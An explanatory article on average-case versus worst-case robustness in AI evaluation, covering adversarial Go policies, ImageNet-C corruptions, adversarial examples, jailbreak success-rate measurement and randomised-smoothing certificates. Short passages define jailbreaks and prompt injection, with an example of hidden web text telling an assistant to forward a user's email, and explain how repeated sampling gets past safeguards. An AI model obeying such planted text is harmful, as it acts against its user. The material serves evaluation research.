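# Average-case tests and worst-case claims in AI robustness reports

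## What average-case and worst-case tests measure

Robustness is the degree to which an AI system keeps behaving correctly when its inputs vary. Researchers measure it either by drawing inputs with a fixed procedure and counting the failures, or by searching for an input that makes the system fail. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same system, and the board game Go provides a clear example.

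KataGo is a Go program that plays far above the level of the best human professionals. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat it. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, after training with less than 14% of the computing power used for KataGo. Amateurs can beat this second program. It beats KataGo by luring it into losing a large ring of stones, a trick that human experts can learn and use against several superhuman programs without computer help. KataGo's strength in ordinary games did not carry over to the worst case, though one would expect it to, since every opponent in Go is trying to win. Wang and colleagues had picked Go because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

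### The two quantities

*Average-case robustness* is how often a system behaves correctly on inputs from a fixed distribution, which the tester chooses without regard to the system's weaknesses. *Worst-case robustness* is how the system behaves on the most damaging input that a specified attacker is allowed to use.

An image classifier makes the definitions exact. Let f be the classifier, and let (x, y) be a photograph and its correct label, drawn at random from a distribution D. Let c be a *corruption*, meaning damage to an input that nobody has aimed at the system, such as snow, blur or electronic noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, draw c from a set C in rough proportion to how often each kind of damage turns up in the world, and take the expected accuracy:

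average-case accuracy = E [ correct(c(x)) ], over random (x, y) from D and c from C

Here correct(·) is 1 if the classifier gives the right label and 0 if it does not. For the worst case, let S(x) be the set of altered versions of x that the attacker may use, for instance every image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a small amount. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a formula for the expected worst loss over such a set. If a wrong answer costs 1 and a right one costs 0, it amounts to this:

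worst-case accuracy = E [ min of correct(x′) over all x′ in S(x) ], over random (x, y) from D

Suppose that every photograph has 100 permitted alterations and that the classifier errs on exactly one alteration of each photograph. Its average-case accuracy over those alterations is 99%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero because every photograph has an alteration that it gets wrong.

The position of the minimum also matters. Hendrycks and Dietterich define adversarial accuracy with the minimum outside the average. Read literally, this describes an attacker who must use a single alteration on all the photographs. Carlini and colleagues put the extreme inside the average, so the attacker can choose a different alteration for each photograph. Accuracy against this attacker can be no higher than accuracy against the first.

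Testers can estimate an average by taking the mean over a few hundred or a few thousand sampled inputs. Carlini and colleagues point out that a minimum can't be estimated this way, because S(x) is usually far too large to enumerate. A successful search gives an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. A failed search is weaker evidence, since a better attacker might have succeeded. The alternative to searching is a *certificate*, which is a proof, sometimes with a stated statistical error, that no allowed change to an input alters the output. A certificate for a road-sign classifier might establish that no change below a given size can switch its output from "stop" to anything else.

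An average holds only for the distribution of inputs it was measured on. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the inputs a system was trained on and those it later receives, as when a driving system trained in a desert city is used in a snowy one. Accuracy can then fall even without an attacker.

### Attackers and their limits

A worst-case claim needs a *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, what it knows, what it may do and what resources it has. Carlini and colleagues divide it into goals, knowledge and capabilities, and the US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks in a similar way. In the Go study, the attacker wanted to win. It could only place stones or pass, like any player. It could run KataGo's neural network on any position but could not read the network's internal parameters. Wang and colleagues also tracked how much computation the attacker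 used, because otherwise someone could "attack" KataGo by training a stronger Go program for longer. Without a threat model, a robustness claim is either impossible to refute or trivially false, since an attacker with unlimited powers could rewrite the system itself.

A *static attack* is fixed in advance and does not change in response to the target. An *adaptive attack* is designed or adjusted against the particular defence under test. KataGo has faced both. After the 2022 result, its developer added positions from the attack to its training, and the defended program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then resumed the attacker's training, this time against the defended program. The attacker's win rate rose from 0% to 92% with a slight variant of the old trick, using 8% of the computing power that the defence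 had used. They also tried nine rounds of alternating attack and defence, but a newly trained attacker beat the resulting program in 81% of games, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power.

A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a language model so that it gives help its safeguards are meant to prevent, for instance by presenting a request for weapons advice as research for a novel. A *universal jailbreak* is one reusable jailbreak that works on most harmful requests in a domain, though the threshold for "most" differs between reports. It is similar to a single alteration that works across all photographs. In *prompt injection*, the attacker hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, meaning to make it act against its user, and doesn't need to talk to the model directly. For example, a web page might contain invisible text that tells an AI assistant to forward the user's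 email.

Developers often add a *classifier safeguard*, a separate model or probe that screens inputs, outputs or internal signals and blocks harmful exchanges. For example, a safeguard might check a chatbot's answer as it is generated and cut it off if it starts to give instructions for making a nerve agent. Developers also commission *red-teaming*, in which people or programs try to make a system fail. Many of the results appear in a *system card*, a report on a model's abilities, risks and safety tests, such as those Anthropic and OpenAI release with new models.

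The usual summary figure is the *attack success rate*, the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. If 12 of 200 attacks draw out a harmful answer, the rate is 6%. The rate depends on the whole test, not only the model. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports that one automated attack succeeded 9.1% of the time and another 24.4% against the same specially trained Llama model, on the same set of harmful requests.

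The choice of requests can also distort the figure. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) reread ten requests that an earlier study had treated as violations of OpenAI's rules on political activities. Complying would clearly have broken the rules in one case, while seven requests were borderline and two were plainly harmless. The judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as a success, can distort the figure too. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that both give way exactly half the time. A judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each can still score one system at 60% and the other at 46%, because it overcounts successes for the first and undercounts them for the second.

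### What clean trials prove

Suppose a tester draws 1,000 inputs at random and the system handles every one correctly. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%. The tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the system fails on less than about 0.3% of inputs drawn the same way.

For n independent trials, the limit comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons reporting operations with no complications, and said it was valid for n above 30. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without complications has shown only that the complication rate is probably below 3%.

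The rule can also be used in reverse, to find how many trials a target rate requires. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applies the exact version to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a driverless fleet does no worse would take 275 million miles of driving without a fatality.

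Tests of language models have a similar mismatch of scale. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A model that passes 1,000 trials without a failure could still have a failure rate of 0.3%, which would mean three million failures per billion queries.

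### What repeated tries do

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each try has a 0.1% chance of success, the probability of at least one success is 63% in 1,000 tries and 95% in 3,000. The 3/n rule uses the same arithmetic for a tester who wants a run with no failures, rather than an attacker who needs only one. A tester with 1,000 clean trials cannot exclude a failure rate of 0.3%, and at that rate the next 1,000 tries have a 95% chance of including at least one success for the attacker.

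Chouldechova and colleagues found this effect in a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, which scored 89% and 31% against the same Llama model. The higher-scoring method sampled 392 responses to each request and counted the request as broken if the best of them succeeded, while the other method sampled only one. If each response had a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed 98% of the time. The difference in the number of samples may explain much or all of the gap.

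In their own experiment, they sent 160 requests, unaltered by any jailbreak, to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness setting turned up. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one of the 50 answers as a success. The study that compiled the requests reported a 31% success rate for that model with one answer per request. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but the judges alone are unlikely to explain a gap of that size.

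The formula is exact only when tries are independent and each has the same chance of success. When the chance varies from query to query, Jones and colleagues replace the power with a product, 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). An average success rate also does not show that some targets are much easier to break than others. If a person learns from each refusal, their tries are not independent.

### Inputs that the sample never contains

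In both calculations, p is the failure rate under one particular sampling procedure, which an attacker has no reason to use. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding the failure. The tests will almost certainly find nothing, and the tester's 3/n limit on p will be correct, but someone who knows the bad input can still make the system fail every time. More sampling from the same distribution won't reveal the failure until the sample is large enough to include the bad input by chance.

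Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate the difference with a checksum, a short code that a sender computes from a message so that the receiver can detect errors. A 32-bit checksum misses roughly one random garbling in four billion. But an adversary who alters the message can compute a new checksum to match, so the receiver never detects the change. The failure rate under random noise is correct, but it doesn't measure how often an adversary succeeds. Defending against an adversary requires a code that depends on a secret key.

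A test built from static attacks has the same limitation, even though each item began as an attack. A fixed list of old jailbreaks is a sample of what worked on earlier systems. The defended KataGo lost no games to its old attacker, and however many more games they played, the results would only have lowered the 3/n limit, without revealing the variant that later won 92% of the time. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues regard resistance to non-adaptive attacks as a bare minimum that is of very limited use as evidence.

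Jones and colleagues run each test query many times, estimate how likely it is to produce the harmful behaviour, and extrapolate from the riskiest queries to a larger deployment. They used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. This improves on counting failures, and it can warn a developer of failures that no test query has yet produced. Jones and colleagues are explicit about the method's limits. It assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and the misuse experiments cover attackers who do not adapt. They name distribution shift as a separate reason why tests miss failures.

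### Where an average is the right measure

Average-case tests suit accidental problems such as fog or typing errors, which are not chosen to make a classifier fail. For accidents, the useful question is how often harm will occur, and a worst-case figure does not measure frequency. Hendrycks and Dietterich observe that speech-recognition researchers concentrate on street noise, background chatter and wind because such noise is always present, while hostile audio is not. Average-case tests are also easier to run and repeat. Any laboratory can test a classifier on a fixed set of damaged pictures such as ImageNet-C and compare its score with one from years earlier. An adaptive attack takes skilled labour, and two teams may get different results.

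Carlini and colleagues counter that worst-case testing can also guard against accidents, because if a capable adversary can't make a system fail, the system is unlikely to fail by chance. That inference is sound, but it applies only when the adversary fails. A successful attack, like the one on KataGo, gives no estimate of how often the failure will happen by accident, and KataGo still plays superbly against anyone who isn't using the trick. Attackers also need a motive, and Carlini and colleagues note that real-world adversaries may have little financial reason to make self-driving cars crash.

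Driverless cars show how much an average-case measurement can establish with enough data. When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles, too few to draw any conclusion about injuries. By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below its benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. Waymo adjusts the human figure for injury crashes that nobody reports to the police and for the mix of streets its cars use, and it concedes that no perfect comparison is available. The benchmark covers surface streets, but not freeways, in the areas where Waymo operates. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, so the 82% does not apply to roads outside that sample.

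## Image classifiers tested on corrupted pictures

ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich released in 2019, is the standard test of how well image classifiers handle accidental damage, and it measures average-case performance. A classifier that handles fog and camera noise well might also be harder to attack, since resisting either accidental damage or an attack requires ignoring changes that leave the subject of the picture the same. Researchers disagree about how far this holds.

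### How ImageNet-C is built

The benchmark starts from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Hendrycks and Dietterich took photographs from its validation set, which is not used to train classifiers, and wrote software that damages them in 15 ways. Three of the corruptions add noise, four blur the picture, four imitate weather or changing daylight, and four are digital, such as pixelation and JPEG compression. Each comes in five severities, from barely noticeable to very heavy, so every photograph has 75 damaged versions. Where possible, Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied each corruption, so the fog, for example, differs from one photograph to the next.

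Hendrycks and Dietterich ask developers not to train on these corruptions, because a classifier trained on them can score well without being any better at handling new kinds of damage. They supply four extra corruptions for use during development, including spatters of rain or mud on the lens.

The scoring uses AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, as its baseline. For each corruption c, let E(s, c) be the share of pictures that a classifier gets wrong at severity s. Its corruption error is

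CE(c) = [ E(1, c) + E(2, c) + … + E(5, c) ] / [ the same sum for AlexNet ]

The *mean corruption error*, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage, and lower is better. Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for the difficulty of each corruption, since fog hides an object more than a change in brightness does. It also means that AlexNet scores 100. ResNet-50, a later network that much of this research uses as its reference, scores 76.7. Its scores on individual corruptions range from 57 for brightness to 89 for frosted-glass blur.

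Readers can easily mistake an mCE of 76.7 for an error rate. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues), a public ranking of robust classifiers, puts the error rates on ImageNet-C at about 61% for ResNet-50 and 79% for AlexNet. ResNet-50 also makes fewer mistakes on uncorrupted photographs, 24% against AlexNet's 43.5%. Corruption therefore adds about 37 points to ResNet-50's error rate and 35 to AlexNet's. Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculate a relative score that counts only these added errors, and ResNet-50 scores 105, slightly worse than AlexNet. They concluded that mCE had improved mostly because overall accuracy had improved, and that robustness to corruption had barely changed.

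The mCE also gives every corruption equal weight, regardless of how often it occurs in practice, so it does not estimate how often a particular camera system will fail. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, object that seven of the 15 corruptions are noise or blur, while ImageNet-C contains no rotated or partly hidden objects. They also found that a network trained on Gaussian noise, which adds a random amount to every pixel value, kept 98% of its accuracy under two other kinds of noise. An otherwise identical network without that training kept only 79% and 87%. Training on one kind of blur similarly helped with the other three. A developer could therefore improve nearly half of the entries in the mCE by training on one kind of noise and one kind of blur.

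### What Hendrycks and Dietterich claimed

Hendrycks and Dietterich presented ImageNet-C as a test of how classifiers handle everyday image damage, not as a test of security. In their abstract, they distinguish it from other recent work on robustness because it does not cover "worst-case adversarial perturbations".

Hendrycks and Dietterich also report that one training method failed as a defence against attackers but made a network much steadier under ordinary noise, blur and weather. The method, adversarial logit pairing, was meant to protect classifiers against *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a classifier, but other researchers soon found a way around it. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested a network trained with this method on a smaller version of their companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, which measures how often a classifier's answer changes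 from one picture to the next in a sequence of nearly identical pictures. The method cut the rate of changed answers by 41%.

### Why errors in noise imply nearby errors

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that a classifier's failures in random noise and its failures under attack have a common cause. The paper treats every possible image as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. The classifier's *error set* is all the images in that space that it gets wrong. Random noise moves a photograph to a random point some distance away, and the error rate in noise is the chance that this point is in the error set. An attacker looks for the point in the error set nearest to the photograph. The error rate in noise and the distance to the nearest error depend on the same set, so measuring one can limit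 the possible values of the other.

The simplest case is an error set with a flat boundary, where the classifier is wrong about everything on the far side of a plane. Let d be the distance from the photograph to the plane, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the plane matters, and that part is itself a normal random variable with standard deviation σ. The classifier errs when it exceeds d, so the error rate μ is

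μ = Φ(−d/σ), and therefore d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. Suppose that σ is 0.1 and that the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is about 0.23 away. The typical length of the noise is σ times the square root of the number of values, or about 0.1 × 388 = 39. An attacker who knows the right direction can therefore cause an error with a change of length 0.23, while random noise of length 39 causes one 1% of the time. If the attacker spread the change evenly over the picture, each value would move by about 0.0006, less than a sixth of one step on the 256-level scale of ordinary digital images.

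The difference comes from the number of dimensions. Noise spreads across all 150,528 of them, so very little of it points towards the plane, while the attacker puts the whole change into that direction.

To move the nearest error from 0.23 to 0.5 under the same noise, d/σ has to be 5, which means the error rate must fall to Φ(−5), or about 2.9 in ten million. The classifier has to make about 35,000 times fewer errors in noise to roughly double the distance to the nearest error. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about ten million noisy copies of a single photograph, all classified correctly, to show with 95% confidence that the rate was that low. A change of length 0.5 is still invisible if it is spread evenly, because each value changes by about a third of a brightness step.

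Real classifiers do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on neural networks, using ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then searched for the nearest error. Most pictures fell close to the flat-boundary prediction, but individual ones can be far from it. For one photograph of a panda, the classifier labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies "miniature poodle", and the formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246. The search found one at 0.189. When they searched for any wrong label, they found an error at only 0.024, where the classifier labelled the panda an indri, a kind of lemur.

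Part of the argument holds for error sets of any shape. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if a classifier gets a share μ of noisy copies wrong, with μ below one half, the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −σ Φ⁻¹(μ). No shape keeps errors further away than a flat boundary does. With 1% errors at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies lie within about 0.23 of an error. The theorem applies only to the noisy copies, so the link between the error rate and the clean photograph's distance from an error rests on the experiments.

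The theorem limits how far a typical noisy picture can be from the nearest error, but it sets no minimum distance. A substantial error rate in noise therefore proves that errors are close to typical noisy pictures. A low rate does not prove that errors are far from the original photograph, because the error set can have a thin spike that takes up little volume but reaches almost to the photograph. A bad corruption score can count against a claim of security, as Ford and colleagues argue when they write that "errors on corrupted images already imply that our models are not secure", but a good score cannot establish security. Noise can support a certificate of robustness, but only for a classifier rebuilt to take a vote over many noisy copies of its input.

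Ford and colleagues recommend noise as an easy check on new defences. Several published image defences that attackers had already broken also did not improve performance under Gaussian noise, so this check would have exposed them. A defence that passes can still be broken. Adversarial logit pairing made a network more robust to noise, but attackers still got around it.

### Whether training for one helps the other

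If errors on noisy pictures and adversarial examples have a common cause, training against one should help against the other. Developers usually train a classifier against attackers through *adversarial training*, in which they attack it throughout training and teach it the right answers for the altered pictures. Ford and colleagues found that this raised overall accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures but greatly lowered it on pictures with fog or reduced contrast. At the highest severity of contrast loss, the adversarially trained network was 55.3% accurate, compared with 85.7% for a network with ordinary training.

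Adversarial training lowered overall accuracy on ImageNet-C in tests by Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), reported in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*. Accuracy fell from 39.2% to 29.1% for ResNet-50 and from 45.0% to 35.0% for the larger ResNet-152. Fog and contrast were again among the worst cases.

Rusak and colleagues point out that earlier studies conflict. Kang and colleagues had found that adversarial training helped against elastic distortion and JPEG artefacts on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, whereas Rusak and colleagues found that it slightly reduced performance on both with the full dataset. Tramèr and Boneh had proved, for one simple classification task, that robustness to small pixel changes does not carry over to rotations. Laugros and colleagues, using a five-class subset of ImageNet and a wider range of corruptions, went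 further, calling adversarial robustness and corruption robustness independent.

Some of this conflict comes from how the studies measure robustness. Rusak and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-50 gets 60.5% of undamaged pictures right, while the ordinary version gets 75.2%. On damaged pictures, accuracy falls by about 31 points for the adversarially trained network and 36 for the ordinary one, so adversarial training helped if robustness is measured by the drop in accuracy. Laugros and colleagues divide the accuracy on damaged pictures by the accuracy on undamaged ones. By that measure, adversarial training did slight harm, because the network keeps 48% of its accuracy instead of 52%.

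Even the file format can change the result. Ford and colleagues tested an ImageNet classifier, trained with noise, on the most severe Gaussian corruption. It classified 57% of the pictures correctly when they applied the noise in memory, but only 10% when they used the published files, which have the same kind of noise but were then compressed as JPEGs. People can hardly see the difference. Nobody designed the compression to fool the classifier, so this is purely an average-case failure. The classifier's average accuracy on one distribution did not predict its average accuracy on a very similar one.

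RobustBench lets readers compare both properties for some of the same networks. The tables that Croce and colleagues distribute with their software run up to 2024. For the attacks, they use AutoAttack, a standard suite of searches that may change each pixel value by up to 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They also accept results from adaptive attacks when these lower a score. The table gives the percentage of pictures that each network classifies correctly.

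| Network, in the tables of Croce and colleagues | Undamaged | Corrupted | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet: ordinary ResNet-50 | 76.5 | 39.5 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet: adversarially trained WideResNet-50-2 | 68.5 | 36.1 | 38.1 |
| CIFAR-10: ordinary WideResNet-28-10 | 94.8 | 73.5 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10: adversarially trained WideResNet-70-16 | 92.2 | 82.8 | 66.6 |

The ordinary CIFAR-10 network gets almost three quarters of the corrupted pictures right and none of the attacked ones, so a network can have a respectable corruption score without any worst-case robustness. On corrupted pictures, the adversarially trained networks score about three points lower than the ordinary ones on ImageNet and about nine points higher on CIFAR-10. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the adversarially trained networks are also larger and the one for CIFAR-10 had extra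 training data.

The average over corruptions also hides large differences. On the most severe fog in CIFAR-10, Croce and colleagues found that an ordinary network classified 74.4% of images correctly, while three adversarially trained ones classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. A developer who chose one of those three for its resistance to attack would have a worse classifier for foggy weather.

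In RobustBench's ImageNet tables, DeiT-B has the best score on corrupted images, 67.6%, and a Swin-L network has the best score under attack, 59.7%. Neither network appears in the other table, so RobustBench has no figure for how DeiT-B performs under attack.

Training on noisy pictures gives modest protection from attacks. Rusak and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50 on pictures with Gaussian noise, and its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%. Its accuracy under attack rose from 18.1% to 28.1%, while adversarial training reached 58.5% under attack. The attacker could change each pixel value by only 0.001, about a sixteenth of what RobustBench allows on ImageNet. Rusak and colleagues ran the test only to make sure that noise training had not made the network easier to attack, and it supports no stronger conclusion.

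Their measurements also show that random noise must be much larger than a deliberate attack to cause errors in a real network. Gaussian noise had to reach a median length of 39.0 before the ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified a picture. An attack with a length of 0.12 cut the same kind of network's accuracy from 75.2% to 41.1%.

### What a successful attack implies about accidents

Engineers concerned about accidental damage also test classifiers with attacks, on the theory that a classifier's weakness under attack is a cautious estimate of its weakness under random damage. Rossolini (2026), in *How Worst-Case Are Adversarial Attacks?*, tested whether an adversarial example represents the risk from random changes of the same size. For each picture that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly, Rossolini drew up to 700,000 random changes and counted the classifier as fooled if any of them caused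 an error. The attacks still fooled the classifier on far more pictures. Random changes matched the attacks only when both were large.

Rossolini then measured how narrow the attackers' targets are by generating noise biased towards the direction an attack has found. A parameter κ sets the strength of the bias. At κ = 0 the noise is random, and at very high values it becomes the attack. For an ImageNet picture, the random part has a length of about 388 on the same scale as κ. Rossolini treats a κ of about 19 as reasonably close to random, and found that the risk at that level tracked the risk from pure noise fairly well across pictures.

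The stronger of two attacks was the poorer guide to how often noise causes errors. Projected gradient descent, which refines its change over many small steps, fooled ResNet-50 on nearly every picture when it could alter each pixel value by up to 4/255. When Rossolini replaced the attack with noise of the same size that leaned towards it at κ = 19, the network erred only 1.5% of the time. κ had to rise to 244 for the error rate to reach 25%. A much cruder, single-step attack fooled the network on 93% of pictures, but noise leaning towards its changes caused errors 9.4% of the time. The many-step search had found failures in very narrow regions, which random noise seldom hits. Rossolini therefore calls it "generally unjustified" to infer the risk of errors under noise from an attack's success.

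This is consistent with Ford and colleagues, who compare a short attack with long noise, whereas Rossolini compares the two at equal length. Both can be right because an error can be very close to a photograph even though random noise of similar length almost never reaches it. With the flat boundary, an attacker needs a change of length 0.23. Random noise scaled down to a length of 0.5, more than twice the length of the attack, would cross the boundary only if it landed about 180 standard deviations from its mean, which in practice never happens.

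In Rossolini's results, the pictures most at risk from nearly random noise were mostly ones that the network had classified with low confidence from the start, while confident answers usually held. When the noise was strongly biased towards the attack, many confident answers failed too. A confidence score could therefore help an engineer find pictures that the network might misclassify because of bad weather or a poor sensor, but it offers little protection against someone who chooses the damage.

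### Corruption scores as evidence of security

Few people seem to present a corruption score outright as proof of security, and none of these papers does. Loose vocabulary is a more common problem. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that the popularity of adversarial research had made "robustness" and "adversarial robustness" interchangeable, and Laugros and colleagues complain that some papers shorten "noise robustness" to "robustness" as well. A reader who sees only "robustness" in a summary has to look up which test it refers to.

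The abstract of the ImageNet-C paper comes closest to a broader claim when it describes the benchmark as "showing which classifiers are preferable in safety-critical applications". This is partly justified if it refers to accidents. If two classifiers are otherwise alike, the one that is more accurate under fog and sensor noise is the better choice for a vehicle. But the mCE weights fog and JPEG artefacts equally, so a buyer would need results for the kinds of corruption the system will encounter. The benchmark does not support the claim if "safety-critical" includes tampering, a reading that the paper's own definitions exclude.

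In *CEB Improves Model Robustness*, Fischer and Alemi (2020) propose a training method that limits how much information a classifier keeps about its input. They say their ImageNet models show "a high degree of robustness on both average-and worst-case perturbations". The average-case claim rests on ImageNet-C. For the worst-case claim, they ran separate attacks with projected gradient descent instead of relying on corruption scores. These attacks can miss the most damaging perturbations, so the reported accuracy under attack is only an upper limit on worst-case accuracy.

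Their experiments on CIFAR-10 also show how much a worst-case result depends on the threat model. One comparison network, which did not use the new method, classified 97.3% of undamaged pictures correctly. Its accuracy was 73% against an attacker limited in the total length of the change, and 0% against an attacker who could move every pixel value by up to 8 steps on the 256-level scale.

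## Image classifiers with proven limits on attack

A classifier can have a low error rate in random noise and still misclassify a thin region of images close to a photograph. *Randomised smoothing* addresses this by replacing the classifier with a vote over its labels for many noisy copies of each picture. Few of the copies fall in a thin region, so the region has little effect on the vote. Performance in random noise then limits what an attacker can achieve against the new classifier. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the tightest such limit for Gaussian noise in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

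### From votes to a radius

Smoothing starts from any ordinary classifier f, the *base classifier*. The smoothed classifier g answers with the class that f gives most often on copies of the picture with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ on every pixel value. Nobody can calculate these vote shares exactly for a large neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them in four steps:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the picture and note the most common class, A.
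2. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count the votes for A.
3. From that count, calculate a lower confidence bound p on A's true share of the vote, with at most a 0.1% chance that the true share is below p.
4. If p is above one half, report class A and the radius R = σ Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

The second step needs new copies because the first batch is biased towards whichever class happened to do well in it. The result is a certificate that g returns A for every picture less than R away from the original. Distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values, which are on a scale from 0 to 1.

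Suppose σ is 0.5 and p is 0.99. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, the radius is about 1.16. If all 100,000 copies get the same answer, p is still slightly below 1. The reasoning behind the 3/n rule applies, but the limit becomes 6.9/n because the error is 0.001 instead of 0.05, so up to 0.007% of all possible noisy copies might get a different answer. That makes p about 0.99993 and the radius about 1.9, the largest that anyone can certify with this noise and this many samples. The radius grows slowly with the number of samples, from 1.6 for ten thousand unanimous copies to 2.2 for a million.

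The formula treats all the other classes as one class with a share of 1 − p. Cohen and colleagues also prove a version with a separate bound for the runner-up, which gives a larger radius when the remaining votes are split. If A has 60% and no other class has more than 10%, the radius at σ = 0.5 rises from 0.13 to 0.38.

### Why the proof works

The noisy copies form a cloud around the picture. An attacker who alters the picture moves the whole cloud, but if the change is small, most of the new cloud overlaps the old one. If f returned A almost everywhere in the old cloud, it must still return A in much of the new one.

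To turn this into a number, Cohen and colleagues look for the worst possible base classifier that still gives A a share p of the original votes. It has to put its wrong answers where the move gains the attacker the most votes, which means where the new cloud is densest relative to the old. For two Gaussian clouds of the same shape, that region is everything beyond a plane at right angles to the move. If the move has length d, A's share of the vote under this worst classifier falls to

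Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ )

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, a move of 0.5 leaves A with at least 91% of the vote, and a move of 1.0 leaves it with at least 63%. The guaranteed share falls to one half when d = σ Φ⁻¹(p), which is the certified radius.

This is the same formula as in the flat-boundary calculation for ordinary classifiers, with p in place of 1 − μ. There it gave the distance at which one should expect to find an error, but for g it gives a distance within which there are none, because a flat boundary is the worst case for a vote. The proof assumes nothing about f, which can be a network of any size or design. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the vote shares alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, since for any longer move some base classifier with the same shares would let the attacker win.

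The proof covers only the smoothed classifier, g, so a company that certified g and then released the base classifier, perhaps because it runs faster, would have no guarantee. g requires a vote for every answer, but an answer needs far fewer copies than a certificate does. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds per picture and was right 65% of the time. It abstained on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close, and on 1% with 10,000 copies.

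An attacker can exploit these abstentions. A change slightly shorter than R can leave A barely ahead, and then g will often decline to answer. The certificate protects against wrong answers but not against abstentions, which may be a problem for a driverless car that needs an answer.

### Results on ImageNet

*Certified accuracy* at radius r is the share of test pictures that g classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Unlike accuracy under attack, it is a lower limit on worst-case accuracy. The table compares the 2019 results with those in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* (2025), in which Lei, Berner and colleagues trained a network to give consistent answers as noise increases.

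| Radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Lei and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 77.4% |
| 0.5 | 49% | 64.0% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 51.2% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 32.6% |

No single classifier achieves all the results in a column, because each row uses the noise level that works best at that radius. More noise makes larger radii possible but lowers accuracy. Cohen and colleagues' classifier for radius 3.0, with σ = 1, certifies 12% of pictures and classifies only 44% correctly when there is no attack. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, review theorems suggesting that some conflict between accuracy and stability is unavoidable.

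Smoothing with too little noise cannot certify larger radii. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) lists a certified accuracy of 69% for ordinary smoothing at radius 0.75 with σ = 0.25, and zero at radius 1.0. With 100,000 samples, the largest radius that can be certified at that noise level is about 0.95, however good the classifier is. Cohen and colleagues' summary table gives σ = 0.5 as the best setting for radius 2.0, which must be a mistake, since the limit at that setting is 1.9.

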